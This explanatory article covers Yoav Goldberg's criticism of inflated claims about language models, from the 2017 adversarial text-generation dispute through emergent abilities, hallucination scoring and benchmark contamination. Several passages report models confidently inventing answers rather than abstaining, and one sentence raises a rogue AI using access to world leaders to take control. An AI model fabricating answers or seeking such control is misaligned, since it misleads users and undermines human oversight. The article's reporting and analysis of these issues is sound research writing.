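# Yoav Goldberg's criticism of inflated claims about large language models and AGI

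## Who Goldberg is, and two disputes over what papers claimed

Yoav Goldberg is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the study of how computers can produce, analyse and understand human language. His Bar-Ilan University profile lists a 2011 doctorate from Ben-Gurion University. According to his home page, he later worked at Google Research in New York and is now professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan and research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for AI. He listed both current affiliations on *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, December 2025), a paper he co-wrote. He also publishes less formal criticism in blog posts, social media threads, short essays and slides, including a 2023 piece on what language models had and had not achieved. When companies claimed that their programs read as well as people, Ruder, who writes a newsletter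 on the field, referred readers to Goldberg's slides.

Most of this criticism concerns language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. A large language model (LLM) is a very big one, and developers now usually train it further to follow instructions. Researchers score and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Some public claims go well beyond any benchmark and concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI. Goldberg's recurring complaint is overclaiming, which is stating or implying more about a system than the evidence supports. He does not make this complaint out of hostility to the technology, and he wrote an introduction to neural networks for language researchers that Ruder, in *NLP for beginners, dialogue & sentence representations*,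 put among the most helpful resources for newcomers.

### The 2017 review of a text generator

On 31 May 2017, five researchers at MILA, a machine learning institute in Montreal, posted *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* (Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2017) online before any peer review. They tried to produce sentences with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that had worked well for images.

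The usual way to train a text generator is to have it predict each next word of real text. During training it always continues from correct text, whereas in use it continues from its own output, so small errors can pile up. A GAN is trained on whole samples instead, by two neural networks in competition. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a sample G(z). The discriminator, D, sees real samples x as well as generated ones and estimates the probability that each is real. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

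$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

D raises it by rating real samples high and generated ones low. G lowers it by producing samples that D rates as real.

Text is harder to generate this way than images because the generator learns from gradients, which show how a slight change in its output would alter the discriminator's rating, and no slight change turns one word into another. Rajeswar and colleagues avoided this problem by having the generator output a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position, instead of picking a word, during training. The discriminator receives real sentences as a series of "one-hot" vectors, each with a 1 for the word that occurs and a 0 for every other word. Rajeswar and colleagues acknowledged that a parallel paper had proposed the same technique, and presented theirs as the more complete set of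 experiments.

Some of those experiments used an artificial grammar of 248 rules. The researchers drew 100,000 five-word sentences from it (with a vocabulary of 36 words) and 100,000 eleven-word sentences (with a vocabulary of 45). Each model generated 1,280 sentences, and a parser checked how many obeyed the rules. A standard GAN scored 99% on five-word sentences and zero on eleven-word sentences, while a variant with a different training objective scored 99% and 96%. On five-character lines of Chinese poetry, the researchers' best model scored 0.878 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with reference texts. The best earlier system scored 0.762. The paper also includes samples from models trained on ordinary English.

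Goldberg replied with a 3,500-word blog post on Medium that opened with an obscenity and a demand that deep learning researchers stop saying they had solved language. Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* summarised the post and the quarrel that followed.

He objected most to the title, because it implied that the authors had succeeded in generating natural language. His substitute title described a slightly improved trick for adversarial training on short sequences from small vocabularies, one that worked to some extent. That fairly describes the experiments with numerical scores, although the English samples came from models with vocabularies of up to 30,000 words. The charge that the authors claimed to have solved language is harder to sustain. In their abstract, Rajeswar and colleagues wrote that adversarial text generation still lagged far behind the usual methods, and called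 their work a step towards the goal. They were less careful in their conclusion, where they called the method effective and the sentences realistic.

A more technical objection, less damaging to the paper than the others, concerned the generator's output. The discriminator receives real sentences as ones and zeros, so to fool it the generator has to put nearly all its probability on a single word at each position. Goldberg doubted that language researchers should encourage a method that produces such outputs. The authors had noticed a related problem, that the discriminator might identify real sentences just by detecting the zeros, but they reported that their choice of training objective kept the generator learning anyway. Concentrating probability on single words also need not make the sentences repetitive, because the variety in a GAN comes from the random input. In one configuration,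 99% of the eleven-word sentences were distinct.

The evaluation was weaker. Goldberg argued that neither of the grammars used in the tests resembled natural language. Rajeswar and colleagues used them because a GAN assigns no probability to a given sentence, which rules out the standard way of scoring a language model. With a grammar, a parser can at least check whether a sentence follows the rules. The researchers themselves called the smaller grammar a toy. The larger one, which they derived from a collection of parsed newspaper text, was richer, but they conceded that the score based on it mostly measured grammaticality. Learning 248 rules doesn't show that a model can generate English, so that claim rests on the printed samples.

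Those samples were often not English sentences. Goldberg mocked "what everything they take everything away from", and said the authors should have consulted someone who worked on language. In the paper, a model trained on newspaper text produced that line, although Synced attributes it to the grammars. This makes the example more telling, because the newspaper experiments came closest to matching the paper's title. Other samples read better, such as "An opposition was growing in China". Rajeswar and colleagues did not report how many were acceptable.

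Goldberg's last complaint was about credit. He used the term "flag-planting" for cases where a reputable laboratory posts a paper early under a broad title, and everyone who later works on the subject has to cite it, however little it achieved.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, answered the next day. He had been calling language the next frontier for deep learning since at least 2014, according to the essay *Language is the next frontier*. LeCun wrote that communities need time to develop a common language and adopt each other's methods, and that Goldberg's reaction did not help. He also defended posting papers on the preprint server arXiv as far more efficient than traditional publication. Goldberg's reply was milder in tone but conceded nothing of substance. He wrote that a sloppy paper with a broad title abuses fast publication, just as patent trolling abuses a patent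 system that is reasonable on the whole. This comparison answers LeCun's defense of arXiv, because researchers can post papers early without giving them broad titles.

Others took sides. Xavier Amatriain, an engineering executive at Quora, thought Goldberg's review amounted to demanding respect because his problem was hard. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, blamed poor incentives for half-baked papers with misleading claims. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics later revised their submission rules, as Ruder noted, but they did so to protect anonymous review, which doesn't affect how papers word their claims.

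Peer review would not have settled the matter. In *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, Reiter, a specialist in text generation, described a paper he had heard presented at NAACL 2016, one of the field's leading conferences. The system was evaluated only with BLEU, which Reiter considers a questionable measure, and one of its main training sets was the output of an older rule-based program. The presenter claimed to beat the state of the art but did not know the earlier work on the problem, and to Reiter the output looked worse than what his community had produced 15 years before. The MILA paper, *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, went on to a workshop in August 2017 with its title unchanged.

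Later work supported Goldberg's assessment of the paper more than the claim in its title. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, found that papers on adversarial text generation typically reported a single score from the best run, although the models could be extremely sensitive to their random starting point. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, tried to explain why the approach never became as popular for text as for images. They argued that training a model to give real text a high probability and training it to produce text indistinguishable from real text are largely the same aim, so the discriminator adds little. Fluent machine text came from next-word prediction, which the MILA group had hoped to avoid.

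### The 2021 criticism of "Stochastic Parrots"

Goldberg has also applied his test to critics of language models. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell, was already publicly controversial when its final version came out in January 2021. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) told people to read the paper and endorsed most of its content, but he had two objections.

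One was that the title asks a question about size that is never answered in the paper. Goldberg identified three main concerns: the environmental impact of training, training data too vast for anyone to know what is in it, and models that, like parrots, repeat the faults of their data. He argued that none of them depends on size. The environmental impact depends on the amount of computation, and a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) can need less of it. The Switch Transformer, one of the largest models listed in the paper, was among the more efficient, while some designs reduce the number of parameters by reusing them but take just as much computation to run. On the other two concerns, a small model can learn from bad data and produce racist or sexist text as readily as a large one. Goldberg thought the framing was harmful because journalists and the public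 had already begun to equate danger with size and might conclude that small models were safe.

Gebru answered on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. In an update the next day, Goldberg called this an odd reading of the title and said it would not save the argument. He accepted that the paper had shown that a large data set does not guarantee diversity or quality, but this is different from showing that a data set can be too large. He left open whether quality might fall beyond some amount of data, which he saw as a question for experiment.

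The best reply on this point came from a commenter, DeNeutoy, who observed under Goldberg's own text that size affects interpretability, the degree to which people can work out why a model behaves as it does. Simple linear models are usually easy to interpret, but one with a billion parameters would not be. If a language model with 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, researchers could probably understand it by brute-force search. Large models also need expensive hardware, which discourages outsiders from studying them. Goldberg had himself named lack of interpretability as an issue underlying the paper, so he overstated his case when he wrote that size "has nothing to do with it". The narrower claim that most of the harms he listed can also occur in a small model still holds.

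He also objected that the authors took political positions without labeling them as political. He took their section on risks to mean that models should not reproduce slurs, stereotypes or the dominant world view of their training data. He considered this a legitimate opinion, though a North American and left-leaning one, and said the authors had left out the alternative view that a model should reflect language as people use it. A program that has never been exposed to a slur cannot detect one in a toxic message, and historians or sociologists may want a model that keeps every bias of the texts they study. He preferred to deal with offensive output case by case, in the application built on the model.

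Several readers replied that Goldberg was arguing against positions the authors had not taken. The commenter deving09 wrote that the suggestions Goldberg attacked were nowhere in the paper, and that earlier work by the same authors had raised many of Goldberg's objections. DeNeutoy pointed out that the disputed section makes a conditional claim, that certain harms may follow if a model produces abusive text and people read it. In an update, Goldberg allowed for this reading but said it had not come naturally to him. He added that anyone who took the section as advice probably already agreed with him, except on the charge of one-sidedness.

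A longer exchange followed with a commenter called MadamePratolungo, who accused him of treating text scraped from the internet as if it were the world. Goldberg answered in April that he had meant only the data: text from Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit, and for some purposes that is what a model should capture. He conceded that current models probably do not do even this, since they over-represent what is common and under-represent what is rare. MadamePratolungo replied that the paper had recommended neither censorship nor a universal fix, but had called for developers to select and document their training data, and asked what his objection to that was. The thread contains no answer from him. Another reader, romanwerpachowski, later objected that small data sets tend to leave out small social groups and that hand selection replaces the bias of the data with that of the researcher.

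### What he asks of a paper

Goldberg makes much the same demands in both criticisms. A title should describe the work, because many people will take away little else. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in a broader complaint about machine learning papers, noted that students, journalists and policy-makers increasingly read them, and suspected that authors' incentives favour attention over scholarship. Goldberg also wants papers to state their limits, and the MILA paper shows that a sentence in the abstract is not enough when the title and conclusion suggest otherwise. The evaluation has to suit the claim. A text generator should be tested on something close to real language, and an argument about model size should compare large models with small ones on the harm in question.

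His demand that authors make their assumptions explicit is the most open to dispute. The commenter jvasilakes called it a diversion commonly used against minority views, and wrote that much research on language models rested on an unstated assumption that bigger is better, yet nobody called those papers one-sided. This is a fair complaint about uneven enforcement, but it is no reason to drop the standard, which would also require the builders of large models to state that assumption.

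## What language models had and had not achieved, in his judgement

Some years before 2023, a panel asked Goldberg what he would do with unlimited computing power and no labour costs. He answered that he would build an enormous language model, if only to prove that some problems would remain unsolved. In *Some remarks on Large Language Models* (2023), Goldberg returned to this prediction, which he now thought partly wrong. OpenAI had recently released ChatGPT, and some people were saying that it had "solved" the understanding of language.

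### Perfect prediction and a huge model

Between about 2014 and 2017 he also gave a popular lecture that seems to point the other way, arguing that a perfect language model would be as intelligent as a person. He started from a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, invented in 1951. Someone picks a text and hides everything after a certain point, and the players guess the next letter in as few tries as they can. Often this takes only a knowledge of spelling or grammar, but the text can be anything, including a conversation, advanced mathematics or the answer to a question on any subject. To do well on all of these, a player has to understand the text, imagine the situation it describes and work out a fitting response. Playing at human level would therefore mean solving every other problem of AI. Goldberg himself noted one objection, that people may also need to ask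 about images and other things that a text-only model has no access to.

The lecture and the panel answer are compatible, because the lecture was about perfect prediction and Goldberg did not expect the technology of the time to come anywhere near it. An imperfect model can predict most text well and still fail on the passages that take the most thought.

Goldberg was surprised by how much an imperfect model could do. In his undated lecture slides, *GPT-3 as a few-shot pattern recognizer*, he praised GPT-3's command of the form of language, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, and was more impressed by how it picked up a task from a few examples. He rated its understanding of language "meh". By January 2023 he had changed his mind, writing that the first release of ChatGPT had solved all the language-understanding problems he'd had in mind when he gave his panel answer, and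 that in this sense he had been wrong. ChatGPT had still not solved everything. Because he never listed those problems in advance, nobody can check how much of his forecast failed, which is a weakness in a critic who asks others to spell out their assumptions.

### The "phase shift" and the dispute over emergent abilities

Goldberg attributed the change to a "phase shift" somewhere between 60 billion and 175 billion parameters. His remark resembles a then-popular claim about "emergent abilities", though he did not use that term. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) had defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion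 got 80%, according to figures collected in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric can produce such jumps. Suppose an answer is L tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then

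$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, steady improvement in p looks very different under the two measures:

| Chance that each digit is right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Accuracy seems to jump, while the number of wrong digits falls linearly. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two all-or-nothing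 metrics. They stressed that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Their explanation covers many of the published cases but probably not all. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to judge arithmetic, because a model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also cite tasks, including translation from French to English, where the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit.

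A later explanation is that chance plays a part. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same kind of model many times from different random starting points. Near the size at which a jump appears, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, even under continuous metrics. The probability of success rose smoothly with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains during training to when a model learns particular attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on. That study used models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, far smaller than those Goldberg had in mind.

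None of this confirms or refutes his claim of a phase shift, because he named no task or metric and was describing how impressive the models had become. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so their results also cannot show what happens between 60 billion and 175 billion.

### Why he thought ChatGPT was more than a language model

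Goldberg thought size was only part of the explanation. He argued that a model trained only to predict existing text lacks grounding, which is a link between words and something outside the text. It can learn how "blue" relates to other words but has no access to the colour. ChatGPT's developers had added three things to such training, and he thought each helped.

Goldberg argued that training on instructions was one way to connect words to human concepts. People wrote requests such as "summarize this text" together with good responses, and developers trained the model on the pairs. Because "summarize" always came before the text and a summary always followed, he argued, the model learned to tie the word to the human concept of a summary. Ordinary text contains such cases too, but he thought direct instruction was easier to learn from, much as it is easier to learn what a dog is when someone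 points at one than by overhearing talk about dogs.

Another addition was program code with comments, which pairs an English description with code that carries it out. He guessed that developers also trained models on programs paired with their outputs, which would be a stronger form of grounding. The last addition was human feedback, which he found the least interesting. He described it as people acting out conversations for the model to copy, though training on instructions already works that way. Three months later he gave a better account, in which the model produces its own answers and people score them. By then he considered such training essential.

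Goldberg called his own case for grounding "hand-wavy", and readers pointed out weaknesses in it. One, dcorney, was half convinced that a model could ground "summarise" or "translate" but asked whether the same method could ever ground "chair" or "dog". Another noted that a programming language is itself a language, so linking English to code does not take the model outside language. Running a program produces something beyond its text, but a model trained on the results still receives them as text. Goldberg replied on 13 January that grounding in these models was probably partial and that he had no way to tell how far it went. He added that some people consider grounding essential for AGI, but that AGI had never been his aim and models could obviously do a great many things without it.

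His narrower point is sound. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepted this under some definitions of meaning, but observed that it does not support strong predictions about models trained on more than language modelling. The argument also gives no basis for predicting how well a model will do on tasks carried out entirely in language, such as translation.

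### Sceptical arguments he found true but uninteresting

Goldberg objected to parts of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in 2021, and in 2023 he responded to a longer list of common complaints about language models. He agreed with nearly all of them but thought they missed what interested him, how well the models handle language. He accepted that training is expensive, but said that costs fall and that the expense doesn't affect whether a model is interesting or useful. He also accepted that models absorb human biases, which he thought called for care in applications but didn't make the models less worth studying. He agreed that they don't understand language as people do, but was "happy with approximate understanding". He answered the complaint that models only connect pieces of text according to statistics by saying that there are a great many wrong ways to connect words, and that it was remarkable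 how often the models avoided them.

Several readers protested that sources, bias and energy use matter a great deal. Goldberg agreed, and explained that he found them uninteresting only as arguments about what models can do with language. The distinction is reasonable, although calling the arguments "boring" obscured it, and it fits some complaints better than others. One reader, pisabell2, argued that the models had no notion of truth at all and was astonished that Goldberg had ended his essay on inclusiveness instead. Goldberg answered that he had touched on truth under other headings.

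Bowman had a more practical reason to be wary of such complaints. He used "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems look less capable than they are, and found it common in research papers. One cause is that papers often study older models. In a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, Google's model of 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, reached 96%. Bowman warned that researchers who understate what systems can do may lose influence over the people who deploy them. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust critics who say it understands nothing, and may ignore them when they correctly report that it does harm.

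### His own list of limits

The limits Goldberg took seriously were more specific. A model trained on several news reports cannot determine whether they describe one event or several similar ones. It also has little notion of time. If one text calls Obama the current president and another calls Biden the current president, the model cannot determine which statement is out of date. A reader suggested attaching a date to every training text, and Goldberg replied to all such proposals that people should try them and discuss the results afterwards.

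He was less sure about rare events, but suspected that models built around what is probable would struggle to recall unusual facts or to list every instance of something. He also wanted modularity, with general skill in language and reasoning kept separate from knowledge of particular facts. This might reduce the training text needed and make biases easier to control. The other three limits he named concerned numbers, the need for vast amounts of text, and what he called "knowledge of knowledge".

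He used that last phrase to mean that a model does not reliably distinguish learned information from guesses. It might at first decline a question for lack of information, then make up details about the same subject once it started generating text.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, published in April, Goldberg (2023) explained how training a model to reproduce correct answers written by people can teach it to make things up. He credited the core of the explanation to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. If the model already has the relevant fact, it learns to use it. If it doesn't, it may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use for other questions, or it may learn to answer confidently without having the fact. Developers can't avoid this by choosing their questions carefully, because they don't know which facts the model has. In reinforcement learning,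 the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, so invented answers usually lose points.

The scores have to make guessing unattractive. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot (+1) + (1-p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Over ten questions with a 30% chance each, the expected result is three right answers and seven wrong ones, for a total of −4, so the model does better by abstaining. At 70% the expected total is +4, so it should answer. Without a penalty for wrong answers, it would do better to guess whenever it had any chance of being right. Goldberg suggested a high score for a right answer, a medium-low one for abstaining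 and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. In the example, raising the score for abstaining from 0 to 0.2 means the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%. He warned that such a scheme is hard to get right, since a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often, or may never say it and so never receive the reward for it.

Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds", but he did not prove it. He reasoned about what training ought to do and gave no measurements. A reader, eminorhan, pointed to a chart in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models trained on human-written answers made things up less often than the same models after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model and by a small margin. The dispute affects the claim that imitation makes models invent more, but not the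 logic of the scoring.

### How three of the limits have aged

Factual reliability has improved but remains a problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models much as in the example above, adding points for right answers, subtracting them for wrong ones and leaving refusals neutral, on a scale from −100 to 100. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. When they didn't give the right answer, GPT-5 gave a wrong one instead of abstaining 81% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 64% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about half of all the questions.

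By late 2026 the best scores were far higher. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index score of only 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%. It still gave a wrong answer instead of declining on roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon is outside the top three for accuracy, so its lead must come from giving fewer wrong answers.

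*HalluWorld* (2026) tests the same weakness in a simulated computer terminal, where the model cannot work out the answers to some questions. On those, even the best models, GPT-5.5 and o3, failed to reply "cannot determine" about a quarter of the time, and Kimi-K2.6 failed 73% of the time. Goldberg's diagnosis has held up well, although models now differ widely in how often they guess.

His doubt about mathematics has not held up. Goldberg observed that models read numbers as "word pieces" that don't match any convenient base, and suspected that they would not get very far without more explicit modelling of numbers. Berti and colleagues report that by 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was solving 96% of the problems in a standard test of school mathematics. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that had long been open. Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting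 models search for a solution before answering, neither of which replaces the word pieces. Berti and colleagues also describe research in which models formed internal representations for arithmetic that nobody had designed. Some developers did connect models to calculators, as a reader of Goldberg's essay noted in March 2023. One could call that explicit modelling, but it would explain reliable sums better than new proofs.

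Language models' need for so much data was "perhaps the biggest technical issue" on Goldberg's list. He worried more that most languages don't have trillions of words in digital form than that children need far less text. He doubted that developers could match their English results in Hebrew, his native language, or even in German, French or Chinese. He argued that translating everything into English and back would work only superficially, because English texts leave out much of what people elsewhere know about their own places, customs and history.

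Language models still need trillions of words to learn a language, while children need about 100 million. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google discussed the reasons for this gap in The Information Bottleneck's *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (2026). The implications for Hebrew are less clear. In 2023 one reader, nirbenz, wondered whether a model could apply some of the structure it learns from English to other languages. The "language-agnostic neurons" that Berti and colleagues list among the mechanisms found inside models lend this idea some support. If models use the same mechanisms across languages, they need less text to become fluent in a new one. They would still need local sources for local facts, so a fair test of Goldberg's worry would use questions that Hebrew speakers wrote about their own surroundings rather than questions translated from English.

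### Agents, his own field and bad advice

Goldberg's later comments are mostly about agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and let it use tools to carry out a task. In *Are multi-LLM-agent systems a thing?*, Goldberg (2024) complained that the label "multi-agent" suggests more power than most such systems have. His example was a program with a "retrieval agent" that fetches documents, a "relevance agent" that filters them and a "summarization agent" that sums them up. The system would work the same way if one called these three tools used by a single agent. He would reserve the term for systems in which at least some agents keep private information from one call to the next. A code checker would qualify if it remembered its earlier comments, but not if it started afresh each time, because it would then be just a function. He also thought that using the term loosely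 did harm, because people who dismiss it as hype may overlook what a real multi-agent system could do.

Goldberg also objected to people dismissing agents altogether. On 14 June 2025 he wrote on the social network Bluesky that calling agents "just software around LLMs" is true by definition but misses the point, because software needs engineering and good practices, which did not yet exist for systems built on language models. In an undated post pinned to his profile, he wrote that looking at deep learning from the viewpoint of natural language processing, his own field, used to broaden people's thinking, but that looking at LLMs that way is "mostly limiting". This fits his experience with ChatGPT, which had dealt with the problems he used to think about as a language researcher. Several of the problems still on his list, such as time and knowledge of one's own knowledge, are not especially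 about language.

On 29 October 2025 he discussed whether a rogue AI might use its access to world leaders to take control. He replied "well maybe", but said he was more worried about a near future in which those leaders act on random AI advice. He didn't argue for that ranking, and both dangers could be real. The second could arise if a leader trusted a model's confident guess, even if the AI had no hidden aims.

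## When a high score or a striking result shows less than it seems

A benchmark score is good evidence of a model's ability only if neither the test questions nor their answers were in its training data. If they were, which is called data contamination, the score may partly reflect memory. This happens easily because developers train language models on text that crawlers collect from the web, where researchers also publish their benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes. A crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or a blog post or lesson that works through the questions. The data that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions may also contain similar questions, and some developers include test questions on purpose to raise their scores.

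An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly and 95% of leaked ones, and a fifth of the test has leaked. Its score is

$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 67\%$$

A model that scores 67% after seeing some of the test questions in training will rank above one that scores 65% without having seen any, even though the second model is better. Outsiders can rarely correct for this, because many companies keep their training data secret, and methods that check a model's behaviour for signs that it has seen a question can miss them.

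### Three precautions proposed in 2023

In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023), Jacovi, Caciularu, Goldman and Goldberg proposed three precautions that individual researchers could take against this problem. Their strict starting rule was to assume that any question that could have entered the training data did.

The easiest precaution is to encrypt the test file before putting it online and to publish the password next to it. A password-protected zip archive is enough. Crawlers then collect only scrambled text, but any researcher can open the file in seconds. "Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text" also recommends a licence that forbids sharing altered versions, to prevent people from reposting the questions unencrypted. Websites that host data sets would have to stop displaying test questions, and researchers would have to leave the worked examples in their prompts out of their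 papers. The licence could also hinder people who want to publish a corrected or translated test. Encryption doesn't protect tests that are already online in plain text.

Researchers can test closed models only by sending questions to the company's servers. Companies often reserve the right to train on whatever users send, so the first evaluation may spoil the test for every later one. Jacovi and colleagues advised researchers to refuse to test such a model until the company offers a way to exclude their questions from training. OpenAI had begun to promise this for certain uses in March 2023, but not for questions typed into ChatGPT. This is the hardest of the three precautions to follow, because a researcher who refuses has no results for the models that readers most want to know about. One refusal also puts little pressure on a company. As a stopgap, Jacovi and colleagues suggested using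 questions that take little work to write, and using them only once.

They also told researchers to avoid questions that appear on the web together with their answers. If a test asks whether a product review is positive, for instance, the original page may show the reviewer's star rating. Even when people write new answers, the page a question came from may reveal them. Benchmark builders should therefore publish the original context of each question and discard those where it reveals the answer. This takes extra work and rules out a source of ready-made answers.

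Jacovi and colleagues considered two older remedies inadequate. The organizers of some benchmarks hide the answers and score submissions themselves, but the questions remain public, so a developer may unknowingly hire people to answer them and then train a model on the results. Such scoring services are also expensive to run, and researchers often bypass them. The other remedy, writing new questions after a model's training has ended, works for that model but not for later ones.

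All three precautions assume that everyone involved wants clean tests. A published password stops a crawler but not a developer who intends to cheat, and the paper explicitly leaves cheating to other research. Many cases still fit the assumption, because careful developers make mistakes. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, where Goldberg works. The model's developers had reported its scores on ZebraLogic. They have since fixed the error, which outsiders could find because the institute publishes its training data.

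Goldberg and Jacovi were also among the seven organisers of the first workshop on data contamination, held in Thailand in August 2024. According to the proceedings, *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (Sainz, García Ferrero and colleagues, 2024), one of the invited talks was about how much contamination there is and how much it matters. Researchers still disagree about how much it matters.

### How far contamination distorts scores in 2026

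When a benchmark's questions and answers are both public, a model can solve some tasks by recalling details it has already seen. SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see, but the original human-written fixes are on the web. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described using GPT-5 to try to extract details of each task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release history.

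OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark but did not estimate how many points the leaks had added. Some tests also made models look worse than they were. Of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, 59.4% had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

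The most direct evidence of leaks comes from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four such models a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then produced other questions from the same test, along with the correct answers, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, two models lost about 1.5 points or less, a third model lost 5.0, and ERNIE lost 16.6, dropping from first place to last.

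That adjustment is harsher than it looks. In the invented example above it would give 48%, well below the model's true 60%, because it also takes away the leaked questions that the model could have answered anyway. The published figures for ERNIE make it possible to work out how the model did on the items with no detected leak:

| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
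|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on those other items. It may have memorised them too, since the researchers counted a leak only when the question, any options and the answer all matched. Or it may have been able to solve most of the test without memorising the answers. The original scores are unreliable either way, but the adjusted ones don't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. The paper's title also overstates the result of this experiment, because one badly contaminated model out of four doesn't establish a trend.

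Its evidence on change over time comes from coding agents. While solving tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what looked like hidden test rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Some of these may be informed guesses. For example, the model listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test checked in a four-part harmony exercise, but textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices. On 89 other coding tasks, the model's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed. It may have memorized the original tasks, or the changed versions may have been harder.

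Contamination doesn't necessarily change which model ranks highest. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models' scores on original and reworded questions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If all models have memorised a test to a similar degree, their scores rise together. But the 47 models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the finding doesn't rule out a recent exception such as ERNIE. Similar rankings also don't show how well a model performs in absolute terms, which is usually what a claim of human-level ability is about.

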